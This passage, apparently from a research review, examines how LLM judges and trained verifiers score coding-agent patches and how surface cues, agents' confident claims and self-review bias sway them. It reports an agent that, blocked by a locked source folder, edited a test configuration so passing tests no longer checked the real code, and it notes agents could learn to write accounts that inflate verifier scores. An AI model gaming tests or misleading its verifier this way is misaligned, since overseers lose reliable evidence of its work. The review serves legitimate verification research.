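The larger Llama does slightly better with the comment on both programs than without any comments, but little better than chance when the comment is only on the incorrect program.

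A verifier that ranks patches by score may be more sensitive to surface changes than these figures suggest. If a correct patch scores 0.84 and an incorrect one 0.80, a cue that adds 0.05 to the incorrect patch's score reverses their order, even though a judge giving yes-or-no verdicts would probably have accepted both patches without it. Moon and colleagues recorded only verdicts, so their experiments would miss such shifts.

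Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, directly tested unequal cues by giving judges a good and a bad candidate together, with a note in favour of one of them. The tasks included code generation, code repair and writing tests. Several kinds of note raised accuracy when they favoured the good candidate and lowered it substantially when they favoured the bad one. Two of the judges were small open models of three to four billion parameters, but a GPT-based judge was also affected. Its accuracy on the test-writing task fell from 77.5% to 62.5% in the worst case, with a note about irrelevant qualities.

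These notes were part of the judge's prompt. One described a candidate as a revision "edited for clarity and correctness". A judge has more reason to believe a statement from whoever wrote the prompt than a comment by the author of the code, so the results may overstate how much a coding agent's own claims would sway a judge.

### Newer models

The models Moon and colleagues tested are well out of date, and a limited search in October 2026 found no repeat of their experiment with current models. The nearest recent evidence comes from security review. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether code was safe or vulnerable, and changed only the text around the code. For C and C++, they used 435 vulnerable functions and 435 harmless counterparts.

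In one comparison, the prompt attributed the code to either a senior security engineer or a newly hired junior developer. In another, it stated that an automated analysis had marked the code as either safe or vulnerable. The table shows how many more functions, in percentage points, each model flagged as vulnerable under the alarming version than under the reassuring one:

| Model | Author: vulnerable code | Author: harmless code | Earlier verdict: vulnerable code | Earlier verdict: harmless code |
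|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | +17.6 | +18.4 | +40.9 | +44.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7 | −1.6 | +28.1 | +32.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.8 | +3.4 | +4.3 | +5.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | −4.4 | −5.8 | −9.3 | −10.9 |

The figures for vulnerable and harmless code are similar in every row, which again suggests that the threshold changed. The newer commercial models responded much less to the author's status than Llama did, and GPT-5.2 flagged slightly more code when a security expert had supposedly written it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was barely affected by the author's status but strongly affected by an earlier verdict. The effect of an earlier verdict is more worrying for coding agents because such a verdict resembles an agent's claim that its tests passed.

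Shahriar and colleagues argue that the author does affect Claude's verdicts, but in opposite directions that nearly cancel out. Claude flagged 12 vulnerable functions only when the junior developer was the author, and 15 others only when the security engineer was. But 27 changed verdicts out of 435 is about 6%, and in Li's experiment, three other judges changed their verdicts on between 8% and 12% of patches when they saw the same patch again later. The opposing effects may therefore be ordinary inconsistency between repeated judgments.

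Comments inside the code may affect a model's verdict less than they did in 2025. Shahriar and colleagues cite earlier work as evidence that the strongest models have become resistant to deceptive comments, but they didn't test this themselves.

### Patches to real repositories

Surface cues could matter more or less for patches than for contest programs. A contest program is short and complete, and its task description specifies what it must do. Whether a patch is correct often depends on code the judge can't see, so the judge is less certain and a cue could sway it more. But agents rarely write a bare "correct code" comment, and their usual comments and summaries may have weaker effects.

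Li tested one such cue on SWE-bench Verified, using patches from 21 configurations of a simple coding agent on 100 issues. Each judge saw every patch in three versions, in random order:

- the patch alone
- the patch with the agent's own final message about it
- the patch with a final message that the same agent had written about a different issue

The third version, with the unrelated message, is a placebo. If any message made a judge more lenient, this one would too. The judges were GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol. About 820 of the patches had failed the hidden tests.

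| Judge | Change in acceptance of failed patches with the agent's own message | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −1.5 points | −4.2 to +1.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.5 points | −2.8 to +1.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +0.6 points | −1.8 to +3.5 |

Li had predicted an increase. The intervals rule out a large average increase for these judges, but not an increase of one or two points. The unrelated message had no detectable effect either, and acceptance of correct patches fell by less than half a point. The gap between the acceptance rates of correct and failed patches, which determines the chance of picking the correct one from a pair, changed by at most one point.

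The judges were unreliable even without a message from the agent. In Li's main analysis, which covered 35 agents and 250 issues, they saw only the issue and the patch. For the median agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini each accepted about 66% of the patches that failed the tests, and GPT-6 Sol accepted 40%. Some of these patches may still be correct. When GPT-5.5 reviewed 175 failed patches that most of the judges had accepted, using the developers' own fix for comparison, it disputed the test result for 41 of them. Even allowing for such cases, many of the approvals were wrong, and an agent's message can't have caused them.

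The experiment covers only a final message, whereas the R2E-Gym verifier read the whole trajectory. An agent usually stops when the task appears finished, so most of the messages probably included a claim of success. Such a common claim could do little to help a judge tell correct patches from incorrect ones. The averages could also hide effects that differ between agents. Gemini 3.5 Flash showed some sign of this, but the other two judges did not.

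In other settings, longer accounts of the work can change a verdict. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that rewording the reasoning of web-browsing agents, while leaving their actions unchanged, made judges approve more failed runs. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) reports that the framing of a pull request description can cause automated security reviewers to miss known vulnerabilities.

The October 2026 search found no experiment that varies the comments, variable names or length of a repository patch while keeping its behaviour fixed. The experiments above also tested only prompted judges. A verifier trained on agent trajectories might be more sensitive to an agent's claims if confident runs succeeded more often in its training data, or less sensitive if that data contained many confident failures. The experiment by Moon and colleagues would be easy to adapt to such a verifier, because adding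 a comment to a patch doesn't change its test result, so the existing labels would still apply.

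## Why would a verifier rely on surface cues, and why does choosing among many patches make it worse?

A verifier would rely on surface cues because its training rewards any feature that predicts passing tests, and a confident summary is easier to recognise than a bug. For coding verifiers, this explanation is mostly an inference from other kinds of model. Choosing among more patches makes the problem worse because each extra patch is another chance for an incorrect one to get a misleadingly high score. This follows from simple probability, but the size of the effect depends on how common such patches are and which problems they occur on.

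### What training rewards

The label on each training trajectory records whether the patch passed its tests, but not why. Any feature more common in successful runs therefore helps the model predict the labels, even if it is unrelated to the code.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 trajectories, half of them successful, and 400 of the successes and 200 of the failures end with a confident summary. A verifier that reads only the summary, and none of the code, should score the trajectories with confident summaries 400/600, or 0.67, and the others 100/400, or 0.25. If a score above 0.5 counts as YES, it classifies 700 of the 1,000 trajectories correctly. Its training loss (the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the right label) is 0.607, compared with 0.693 for a verifier that always answers 0.5.

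Training still rewards reading the code, because the verifier could get the other 300 runs right that way. But this is much harder to learn, because the verifier has to work out what the patched program does, sometimes without seeing all the files involved. The numbers are invented, and the real association could be much weaker, because agents often claim success whether or not the patch works.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. For a verifier, switching to a different agent might be enough to cause that failure. If the new agent ends every run with a confident summary, the verifier in the example gives every patch 0.67, so its scores don't help choose among them.

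Weaker models may rely more on surface cues. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that smaller language models trained on preference data relied more on simple features such as length. That study did not involve coding verifiers.

Prompted judges need a different explanation, since they have had no training as verifiers. They may have learned from ordinary code that comments and descriptions are usually accurate, but that assumption is no longer reasonable when they are choosing among failed attempts.

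### Code that looks right

Surface cues should matter most when the model can't work out what the code does. *The Counterfeit Conundrum* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested this ability by asking models to judge equal numbers of correct and "counterfeit" programs. A language model had written the counterfeits, which were wrong but passed a weak check. For one set of problems, the check was passing at least 10% of an extended test suite.

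CodeLlama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 judged solutions correctly about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4 reached about 80%. Models that could solve a problem were not much better at judging solutions to it. In one case, GPT-3.5 approved a function that only counted opening and closing brackets, although its own version of the function accounted for their order.

In another test, the models saw a program and an input, without the task description, and predicted the output. When a counterfeit gave the wrong output, the models other than GPT-4 frequently predicted what a correct program would have returned, sometimes more often than they predicted the actual result. They seem to have responded to what the code resembled rather than what it did. Function names could have contributed, since a name like `same_length` reveals the intended behaviour, but Gu and colleagues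 didn't isolate their effect.

These models are far out of date. GPT-5.2 predicted the output of unaltered short programs almost perfectly, but the newer judges in Li's experiment still accepted many failed patches. Neither experiment repeated the 2024 test, so neither shows how much models have improved on it.

### Recognising an easy problem

Cues to a problem's difficulty can raise a verifier's accuracy and AUC without helping it choose among patches for the same issue.

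Take an easy issue with 8 correct patches out of 10 and a hard one with 2 out of 10. The table compares two imaginary verifiers, counting a score above 0.5 as YES and a tie as half a win in the AUC:

| What the verifier recognises | Scores on the easy issue | Scores on the hard issue | Accuracy | AUC | Correct picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the difficulty of the issue | 0.8 for every patch | 0.2 for every patch | 80% | 0.80 | 50% |
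| Only which patches are better for the issue | 0.4 if correct, 0.2 if not | 0.9 if correct, 0.6 if not | 20% | 0.36 | 100% |

The first verifier is perfectly calibrated but picks patches no better than chance, while the second always picks a correct patch despite very low accuracy. The usual YES/NO training favours the first because it treats each trajectory separately and doesn't compare patches for the same issue.

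Real verifiers recognise both how difficult a problem is and which runs solve it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) measured this using 22 runs on each of 492 problems, taken from runs that Jain and colleagues had released with their verifier's scores. A problem's average score correlated at 0.59 with the share of runs that solved it, so the verifier did respond to difficulty. However, its AUC fell only from 0.79 when runs from all problems were pooled to 0.75 when runs were compared within the same problem. The verifier kept most of its advantage over chance, so recognising difficulty can't be the main reason for its AUC.

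Other verifiers may depend more on recognising which issues are difficult. On runs from Qwen3-Coder-Flash, Shum and colleagues found almost the same pooled AUC for the SWE-Gym verifier (0.776) and their own (0.783). With 32 patches per issue, however, the SWE-Gym verifier picked a correct patch on 51.2% of issues and theirs on 62.0%, compared with 51.6% for a single attempt. The SWE-Gym verifier may have done worse because it relied more on recognising difficulty, made a few mistakes at the very top of its ranking, or had a shorter input window.

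A cue that is linked to failure across problems can be linked to success among runs on the same problem. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) analysed 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified. Earlier studies had linked long trajectories to failure, but when they compared runs on the same problem, the successful ones tended to be longer. Hard problems produce both longer runs and more failures, which can hide this pattern when runs on different problems are pooled.

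A verifier that had learned to score long runs lower could then rank the wrong attempt higher when comparing two. This may not hold for repeated runs of a single agent, because the comparison within problems was between different agents, and a stronger agent might both work longer and succeed more often.

### How a rare cue can decide the choice

Suppose that a verifier is excellent except for one weakness, and make these assumptions:

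- Each patch is correct with probability 0.35, independently of the others and equally on every problem.
- A surface cue occurs on 5% of incorrect patches and puts them above all other patches.
- No correct patch has the cue.
- Otherwise, the verifier ranks every correct patch above every incorrect one.

A randomly drawn patch has a 0.35 probability of being correct, a 0.65 × 0.05 = 0.0325 probability of being incorrect and having the cue, and a 0.6175 probability of being incorrect without the cue.

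The pick is correct if none of the K patches has the cue and at least one is correct. The probability that none has the cue is 0.9675^K. This includes the cases in which all K patches are incorrect without the cue, which have probability 0.6175^K, so these must be subtracted:

P(correct pick) = 0.9675^K − 0.6175^K

| Patches (K) | At least one is correct | The pick is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
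| 4 | 82% | 73% |
| 6 | 92% | 76% |
| 16 | 99.9% | 59% |
| 26 | Over 99.9% | 42% |
| 32 | Over 99.9% | 35% |

The first few patches help because they make it likely that at least one is correct. After that, another patch is more likely to hurt than help. With six patches, a seventh has a 1.9% chance of being the first correct one when no earlier patch has the cue (0.055 × 0.35). It has a 2.5% chance of having the cue and displacing a correct pick (0.765 × 0.0325). With 32 or more patches, the verifier does slightly worse than choosing at random.

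A correct patch scores above 95% of incorrect ones, so this verifier has an AUC of 0.95. But as the number of candidate patches K grows, the highest score is more likely to come from the 5% of incorrect patches that score above the correct one.

The harm comes from always choosing the top-scoring patch. If the verifier instead chose at random among all patches that scored at least as high as the correct ones, its success rate would level off at 0.35/0.3825, or 91.5%, as K increased. Iyengar proves that, with independent patches, success under this kind of rule never falls as more patches are added.

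Averaging several scores for each patch would remove random errors, but not errors caused by a cue that fools the verifier every time. Using different judges may not help either. On a set of maths problems, Iyengar found that a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote over nine judge calls made almost no difference on those problems, but helped on a set of science questions.

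### If correct patches have the cue too

The result changes a great deal if the cue also occurs on correct patches. Iyengar gives a general formula for this. Sort the scores into bins from lowest to highest, and let R_b be the probability that a patch falls in bin b or lower. Then:

P(correct pick) = Σ_b (R_b^K − R_{b−1}^K) × (share of correct patches in bin b)

The first bracketed term is the probability that the highest score among the K patches falls in bin b. As K grows, the highest score becomes almost certain to fall in the top bin, so the success rate approaches the share of correct patches in that bin.

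In the example, the top bin contains the patches with the cue. The next table keeps the cue on 5% of incorrect patches and varies how many correct patches have it. It assumes that the verifier can't distinguish between two patches that both have the cue:

| Patches (K) | Cue on no correct patches | Cue on 5% of correct patches | Cue on 50% of correct patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% | 35% |
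| 6 | 76% | 77% | 83% |
| 26 | 42% | 52% | 84% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 35% | 84% |

Following a surface cue does little harm if the cue is ten times as common on correct patches as on incorrect ones, because it is then good evidence of correctness. But if the cue is equally common on both, it gives no information about correctness, and with enough patches to choose from, the verifier's choice becomes random with respect to correctness.

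The verifier might also add a bonus for the cue and still distinguish correct from incorrect patches among those that have it. If 5% of correct patches and 5% of incorrect patches had the cue, the success rate at K = 26 would then be 63% instead of 52%, and it would approach 100% as K increased.

The results depend just as much on the assumption that all problems are equally hard. Suppose the agent can't solve 40% of the problems and succeeds 58% of the time on the rest, so its average success rate is still 35%. If only incorrect patches have the cue, success peaks at 54% with four patches and falls back to about 35% with 26.

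The cue might instead occur on only one problem in ten, but on half of the incorrect patches for those problems. It would still be on 5% of all incorrect patches, but the verifier would pick a correct patch about 90% of the time at K = 26. This could plausibly happen if an agent keeps misunderstanding the same problem and reports success every time. The overall rate of misleading patches is therefore not enough to predict a verifier's performance.

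### Over-optimising a reward model

Researchers have studied the same effect in reward models, which score a language model's answers and are usually trained on human preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people and trained other reward models to imitate it. Choosing the answer that an imitation scored highest from a larger set of answers raised the gold score at first, but as the set kept growing, the gold score eventually fell.

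A common measure of selection strength is the KL divergence between the distribution of chosen patches and the model's ordinary distribution. For the best of K patches without ties, it equals ln K − (K − 1)/K. This is 0.96 for K = 6 and 2.30 for K = 26, so selection strength grows slowly with the number of patches.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on how much selection can gain. In their theoretical model, the true quality of answers follows a normal curve with standard deviation σ, and the reward model learns from M comparisons between pairs of answers. If B is the permitted KL divergence and p is the probability that an answer is relevant to a given prompt, then:

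average gain ≤ σ √(2 × min(B, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Once B exceeds the second term, choosing more aggressively can't raise the limit, because the comparisons don't contain enough information. A reward model may do worse than the limit, so its results can level off or fall. The predicted pattern closely fitted experiments with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, including some that picked the best of N answers. These were general reward models trained on comparisons, while most coding verifiers learn from test results.

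Imperfect tests also limit the value of extra attempts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied language models that try again until a program passes its unit tests. Some wrong programs pass, and further attempts can't make a passing program less likely to be wrong. With a penalty for wrong submissions, the best number of attempts was often below 10.

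### Do coding verifiers get worse with more patches?

The evidence on coding verifiers is mixed. Best@K for Jain and colleagues' verifier levelled off at 42.8% with 26 patches, and they don't report a fall. The worked example gives almost the same figure at K = 26, but this is a coincidence, because nearly every problem in the example has a correct patch by then, while their agent had produced no correct patch for 178 of the 500 problems.

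Iyengar's analysis of the same verifier suggests that the top of its ranking is fairly reliable. For every number of runs tested from 2 to 16, submitting the highest-scoring patch solved more problems than choosing at random among patches above a fixed threshold (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7). In the worked example, by contrast, choosing at random above a threshold that lets through every correct patch does better than submitting the highest-scoring patch from K = 2 onwards. This is evidence against the verifier having a cue as damaging as the one in the example, although it could have a milder weakness.

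*LLVM-Bench* (2026) tested systems on issues in the LLVM compiler project and found that pooling all 36 candidate patches from several models and agents did not necessarily give the highest success rate. The researchers suggest that the extra candidates may have included more incorrect patches and made the right one harder to find. Since the candidates came from different systems, some of the added ones may also have been weaker.

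The clearest sign of a decline comes from Shum and colleagues, who found that verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 trajectories could get worse as K increased. They suggest that a larger set is more likely to include trajectories unlike the training data, and that one incorrect trajectory with a very high score is enough to make the verifier choose wrongly. This explanation matches the selection effect in the worked example, but an unfamiliar trajectory may not contain a surface cue, so the cause of the high scores remains unclear.

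## Should a verifier read the agent's own account of its work?

A verifier should probably read the output of the agent's tools and treat the agent's statements about its work as claims to check. Withholding the whole trajectory prevents a confident but mistaken agent from misleading the verifier, but it also removes file contents and test results. The evidence for this recommendation is indirect. Recent studies have measured how reliable agents' claims are and how well reviewers do without them, but they didn't test the same verifier on tool output with and without the agent's commentary.

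### The case for each side

Raghavendra and colleagues withhold the agent's trajectory from their rubric verifier because the agent's thinking might unduly influence it. The verifier scores the patch using the issue, the patch itself and material the verifier has prepared. An agent that has misread an issue will usually explain its patch in terms of that misreading, and a verifier that reads the explanation may make the same mistake.

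SWE-RM, a verifier trained by Shum and colleagues, instead scores whole trajectories, because these show what the agent tried and observed, including tests it ran and fixes it abandoned that a patch doesn't record. SWE-Critix, another recent verifier, scores whole trajectories for the same reason.

In R2E-Gym, the verifier chose better when it saw the trajectory than when it saw the patch alone. Both those for and those against showing a verifier the agent's account can cite this result, because the improvement could reflect either bias or useful evidence.

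The risk of reading the agent's account also depends on how people use the score. If the score is a reward in reinforcement learning, the agent could learn to write accounts that raise the score without writing better patches. The risk is smaller when the verifier only chooses among finished runs from an agent that never trained against it, because that agent has had no chance to learn this.

### Tool output, claims and tone

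Much of the disagreement comes from treating the trajectory as one thing. In the Django example, Patch B fixes the username pattern in only one of two classes. Its trajectory might contain all of the following:

| Part of the trajectory | Invented example | Value to a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Tool output | The opened file, with both classes in it | Evidence about the code |
| Claim | "Both username classes now reject trailing newlines" | Checkable against the patch and the file |
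| Tone | "Great, this works perfectly!" | Neither evidence nor checkable |

A verifier that receives only the patch can't be swayed by false claims or enthusiasm in the agent's account, but it also doesn't see the files the agent opened. Giving it the tool output as well would supply that evidence without the agent's interpretation.

Removing the agent's claims also removes information about what to check. Checking a false claim can lead the verifier directly to the defect. How much the claims help depends on how often they are wrong and how often the wrong ones matter.

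### Claims about the code and the task

In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a simple coding agent with four open-weight models on 100 problems from SWE-bench Pro. They kept each model's full reasoning, which commercial models typically hide and which is much longer than the brief comments agent frameworks usually record. A language model then split the reasoning into separate claims, about 191 per run. An assessment agent checked each claim against the original repository, the task description and library documentation, without seeing the patch or the test results.

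The assessment agent rejected 11.2% of the 76,537 claims. The researchers checked 896 of these rejections by hand and agreed with 86.3%, which lowers the estimated share of false claims to 9.6%. The true share could be higher, because nobody looked for false claims that the assessment agent had missed. Agents understood the task better than the code. The assessment agent rejected 5.5% of claims about the requirements, compared with 13.5% of claims about existing code and 14.7% of claims that a particular fix would work.

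In one run, the agent added a `validate` method to the settings for Redis, a data store, and claimed that the program would call it when loading the configuration. The program validates only the top-level sections, so the method never runs and invalid settings still get through. The patch looks reasonable by itself. A verifier would need to see the loading code to find the mistake, and it could learn where to look from the agent's claim.

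However, a verifier that rejected every run containing a false claim would reject nearly all the successful ones. The assessment agent found at least one false claim in 205 of the 212 successful runs, and in 186 of the 188 failed runs. The two runs with the most false claims, 128 each, both succeeded. Agents often correct a false belief later, or write a patch that doesn't depend on it.

Counting false claims doesn't help much either. Failed runs averaged 25.2 false claims and successful runs 17.9, mainly because agents made more claims of every kind in failed runs. On the 38 problems that some models solved and others didn't, the share of false claims was 1.9 percentage points higher in failed runs, but the 95% interval ran from −0.2 to 4.0, so the difference could be due to chance. This comparison is the closest to a verifier's task of choosing among patches for the same issue.

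### Which false claims matter?

To find the claims that led to defects, Wang and colleagues wrote a correction for each of the 188 failed patches and searched the agent's reasoning for related false claims. They found 182 in 127 runs. The assessment agent had rejected 4,741 claims in the failed runs, so only about one false claim in 26 was directly linked to a defect.

They then replayed each run to just before submission, told the agent what was wrong with one linked claim, and let it revise the patch. The agent fixed the related defect in 162 of 182 cases (89.0%). Yet correcting all the linked claims in a run resolved only 22 of the 188 failed runs (11.7%). Many patches had other defects, and the tests didn't cover some of the repaired behaviour.

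The 89.0% result shows that agents can use a precise correction, but it is weaker evidence that the false claim caused the defect. The researchers already knew what was wrong with the patch when they wrote the correction, and the person who identified the false claim also judged whether the agent fixed the defect. They don't describe a comparison in which they told the agent only that its patch was wrong.

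Even that much information can help. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, sent agents a single message that verification had failed. Agents then repaired 28% to 60% of newly failing tests, depending on the model, compared with 8% to 30% without the message. The tasks differed from those in the replays, so these figures can't be subtracted from the 89.0%, but some of the repairs in the replays might have happened without the specific correction.

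The reasoning also contains expressions of doubt that a verifier could use. In a run on the forum software NodeBB, the agent had to reserve certain tags for privileged users. It considered whether the tags should be case-sensitive and settled on "Probably exact" matching without checking. NodeBB converts every tag to lower case, so an ordinary user could create the reserved tag `locked` by typing it in capitals. Tone can therefore be informative when it shows doubt about a specific point, although the verifier still has to check that point in the code.

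Checking the agent's claims would miss other defects. In 61 of the failed runs, the researchers found no false claim linked to a defect. One agent correctly listed a function it had to move to a new file, deleted it from the old file, and never added it to the new one. A verifier that trusted the reasoning would approve this patch, while one that compared the reasoning with the patch could notice the missing function.

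### Claims that the work was tested

Wang and colleagues excluded claims about an agent's own edits and tests, so their 9.6% doesn't measure how often "all tests pass" is false. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined a claim of this type in *Knowing When to Stop*. Their agents finished a run by filling in a form with a yes-or-no field, `verified`, for whether tests passed.

In one part of the study, a "yes" counted as supported only if the agent had run a relevant check on the code it submitted, after its last change to the source code. A "yes" could be unsupported even if the patch later passed the hidden tests, because the agent might have been right without checking.

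Qwen3-Coder-30B attempted 149 SWE-bench Verified problems under each of two setups. One setup could send the agent reminders about blocked files, but it sent none on these problems, so the two sets of runs are close to repeats. One set had 14 unsupported claims and the other had 13, or about 9% of runs, and each had one undecided case. A single AI assistant with access to the overall results judged the claims, so the figures need independent confirmation.

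Unsupported claims can explain only a small part of the failures. In the set with 14 unsupported claims, 74 runs failed the hidden tests. Even if all 14 claims and the undecided one came from failed runs, in the other 59 failures the agent either didn't claim to have verified its work or had run a relevant check after its last edit. A verifier that rejected every run with an unsupported claim would still have to find the errors in most of the incorrect patches.

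There is no reliable general rate of false verification claims. Chen and colleagues' main experiment covered eight models, mostly in deliberately damaged environments, and 5,674 runs ended with `verified` set to "yes". They found support for 37 of these claims, contradicted 17 and left the other 5,620 unresolved, so the false share could be anywhere from 0.3% to 99.35%.

Their criterion for a supported claim is still a sensible way to read tool output. A test result is much less useful if the agent edited the source afterwards, and useless if the test ran different code. In one run with a locked source folder, an agent changed a test configuration file to load a replacement for the code it couldn't edit, so a passing test would not have checked the project's own source.

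Tool output can also mislead by accident. One of Wang and colleagues' agents wrote part of its patch by hand and gave the length of a new file as 77 lines when it had 81. The full file had compiled in the agent's environment, but the submitted version was cut short and the build failed. The compiler output was genuine but did not apply to the shortened file in the patch.

### Reviewing the code without the account

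Withholding the agent's account removes one possible source of error, but the verifier must still be able to judge the code. Cuadron and Gupta tested this ability with ten recent models. Agents had worked through series of 20 requests on Python projects, and hidden tests had graded the code for every request. From each model's work, they took 109 wrong implementations and paired each with a correct one by the same model for the same request.

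Each of the ten models then reviewed all 2,180 implementations and accepted or rejected them. Reviewers received finished code and didn't know who had written it. They could also write and run tests, which made the task easier than execution-free verification. Across all 21,800 reviews, they were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Pairs with both verdicts right |
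|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was the best of the ten at telling wrong code from correct code. Given a correct and a wrong version, it would pick the correct one about 58% of the time if it took the version it accepted and chose at random when its verdicts matched. GPT-6 Astra rejected more wrong code than the others, but it would pick the correct version only about 51% of the time because it rejected correct code almost as often.

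This test is demanding because each request is paired equally often with correct and wrong code, so recognising the difficult requests doesn't help a reviewer. Agents had submitted the wrong implementations as finished, so obvious mistakes were probably rare. Language models wrote the requests from the hidden tests, and no person has reviewed these requests yet, so some of the disputed code may be the result of an unclear request.

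Nearly all the reviewers ran tests that exercised the code, but a reviewer's tests failed the wrong version and passed the correct one in at most 13% of pairs. Trajectories often include a passing test that the agent wrote itself, and this result makes such a test weaker evidence that the code is correct. A verifier should give more weight to the project's existing tests, which don't depend on the agent's understanding of the issue.

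The three GPT models were also more lenient with their own code, even when the author's name wasn't shown. Each accepted between 68% and 82% of its own wrong implementations, but only 37% to 52% of those by other models. They also rejected less of their own correct code, by a similar margin, so they were no better at telling correct code from wrong code. A model may find its own style familiar, or it may interpret a request the same way when it reviews as when it writes. Hiding the agent's account doesn't make a reviewer independent if the same model wrote the code.

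Cuadron and Gupta didn't repeat the reviews with the trajectory included, so their results can't show whether it would have helped. The *Frozen Judges* experiment added only the agent's final message, which made almost no difference. Neither study tested whether including the tool output helps, although it is the part of the trajectory with the strongest case for inclusion.

### Hiding the issue or the patch instead

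RETRACE uses the trajectory but controls what the model can see at each step. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework*, designed it to avoid a weakness of ordinary self-review, where the model checks a patch under the same reading of the issue that produced it. RETRACE needs no training and works as follows:

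1. The model receives the issue and the trajectory, but not the patch. It reconstructs the agent's reasoning as a list of evidence from the repository, a chain of steps from the issue to a repair, and a description of the intended repair. Each step must rest on the issue, the evidence or an earlier step.
2. The model receives the patch and the trajectory, without the issue or explicit restatements of it. It describes the problem that the patch appears to solve.
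3. The model compares this description with the real issue and answers "same", "partial" or "different", with a list of disagreements.
4. It checks whether the patch carries out the intended repair from step 1. If it finds a mismatch in either comparison, it decides whether the reasoning, the code or both are at fault, and writes instructions for a revision.

The agent revises the patch, and RETRACE repeats the later steps until the patch matches the issue or the agent reaches the revision limit.

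For Patch B in the Django example, step 2 might produce "ASCII usernames can end in a newline". The issue concerns both kinds of username, so the answer in step 3 should be "partial". Hiding the issue in step 2 helps because a model that has been shown the issue may report the intended behavior as what the patch does. Hiding the patch in step 1 prevents the model from making up a justification for whatever the agent wrote.

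The enthusiasm in the agent's messages should also influence the verdict less, because the comparisons use reconstructed descriptions instead of the agent's original words. However, the model that writes those descriptions still reads the trajectory.

On the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a simple agent using GPT-5-mini solved 56.2% without RETRACE and 63.2% with it, a gain of 35 problems. With MiniMax-2.5, the agent's success rate rose from 75.8% to 79.4%, a gain of 18 problems. With another agent, OpenHands, the rates rose from 37.5% to 56.7% and from 62.5% to 70.0%. The OpenHands figures can't be from single runs on all 500 problems, because 37.5% and 62.5% of 500 aren't whole numbers. A set of 120 problems would fit all four figures.

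Li and colleagues also compared RETRACE with Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own work. RETRACE did better with both models and both agents, although Self-Refine used a similar amount of extra computation. This suggests that the reconstructions help beyond giving the model a second attempt.

A higher success rate after revision doesn't show how accurate the verdicts are. A gain of 35 problems could come from repairing 35 patches and damaging none, or from repairing 50 and damaging 15. RETRACE also works on one run at a time. If it were used to choose among many patches, it would often produce ties, because its comparison with the issue has only three possible answers.

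An agent usually writes a script to reproduce the bug, and the script and its output can also reveal the hidden issue, even after someone removes every restatement of it. The description in step 2 would then partly repeat the issue, and the comparison in step 3 would be too favourable.

RETRACE is probably best at catching patches that solve the wrong problem or only part of the right one. It may be weaker when the agent targets the right problem but its fix doesn't work. In the Redis example, a model could infer from the new `validate` method that invalid settings were getting through and answer "same", even though the program never calls the method. To avoid this, it would have to detect that nothing in the repository supported the agent's claim about the loading code. Such cases are common. Of the 182 false claims that Wang and colleagues linked to defects, about a third were about the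 requirements, and nearly all the others were about how existing code behaves or whether a fix would work.

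## Does running tests as well correct the bias?

Running tests improves the choice of patch, but the execution-free verifier remains as biased as before. In R2E-Gym, Jain and colleagues picked a correct patch on 51.0% of SWE-bench Verified problems when they combined test results with the execution-free score, compared with 42.8% when they used the score alone. An incorrect patch with a misleadingly high score can be rejected if it fails tests that a correct patch passes, but if both pass the same number of tests, the choice still depends on the execution-free score.

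### How test results become a score

Jain and colleagues trained a second agent to write tests that could stand in for the hidden ones. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 2,203 test-writing runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with little filtering for quality. The agent reads the issue, looks at the project's existing tests, and writes a script of ten tests for different inputs and edge cases. It can run commands, so it gets some feedback on whether its script runs. In the main experiment, the agent seems to have run seven times per problem, producing up to 70 tests.

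The verifier also uses regression tests, which are existing tests that check whether a patch has broken something else. Only the patches with the best regression result among the candidates keep their points:

test score = number of generated tests passed, if the regression result equals the best one; otherwise 0

A patch that passes every generated test therefore scores zero if it breaks one more existing test than its best competitor.

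### Tests that don't separate the patches

Jain and colleagues measured two weaknesses of generated tests. Let Pass(p, t) be 1 if patch p passes test t and 0 if it fails. For each test, take the maximum of this value over the incorrect patches and over the correct patches. The maximum is 1 if at least one patch in the group passes. Then:

distinguish(t) = 1 if max over incorrect patches ≠ max over correct patches, otherwise 0

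toxic(t) = 1 if max over incorrect patches > max over correct patches, otherwise 0

The distinguishability rate and the toxicity rate are the averages of these values over all the tests for a problem. A toxic test is one that some incorrect patch passes and every correct patch fails.

Four invented tests for the Django username issue show how the formulas work. Patches A and C are correct, B fixes only the ASCII class, and D still accepts the bad username:

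| Generated test | A | B | C | D | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
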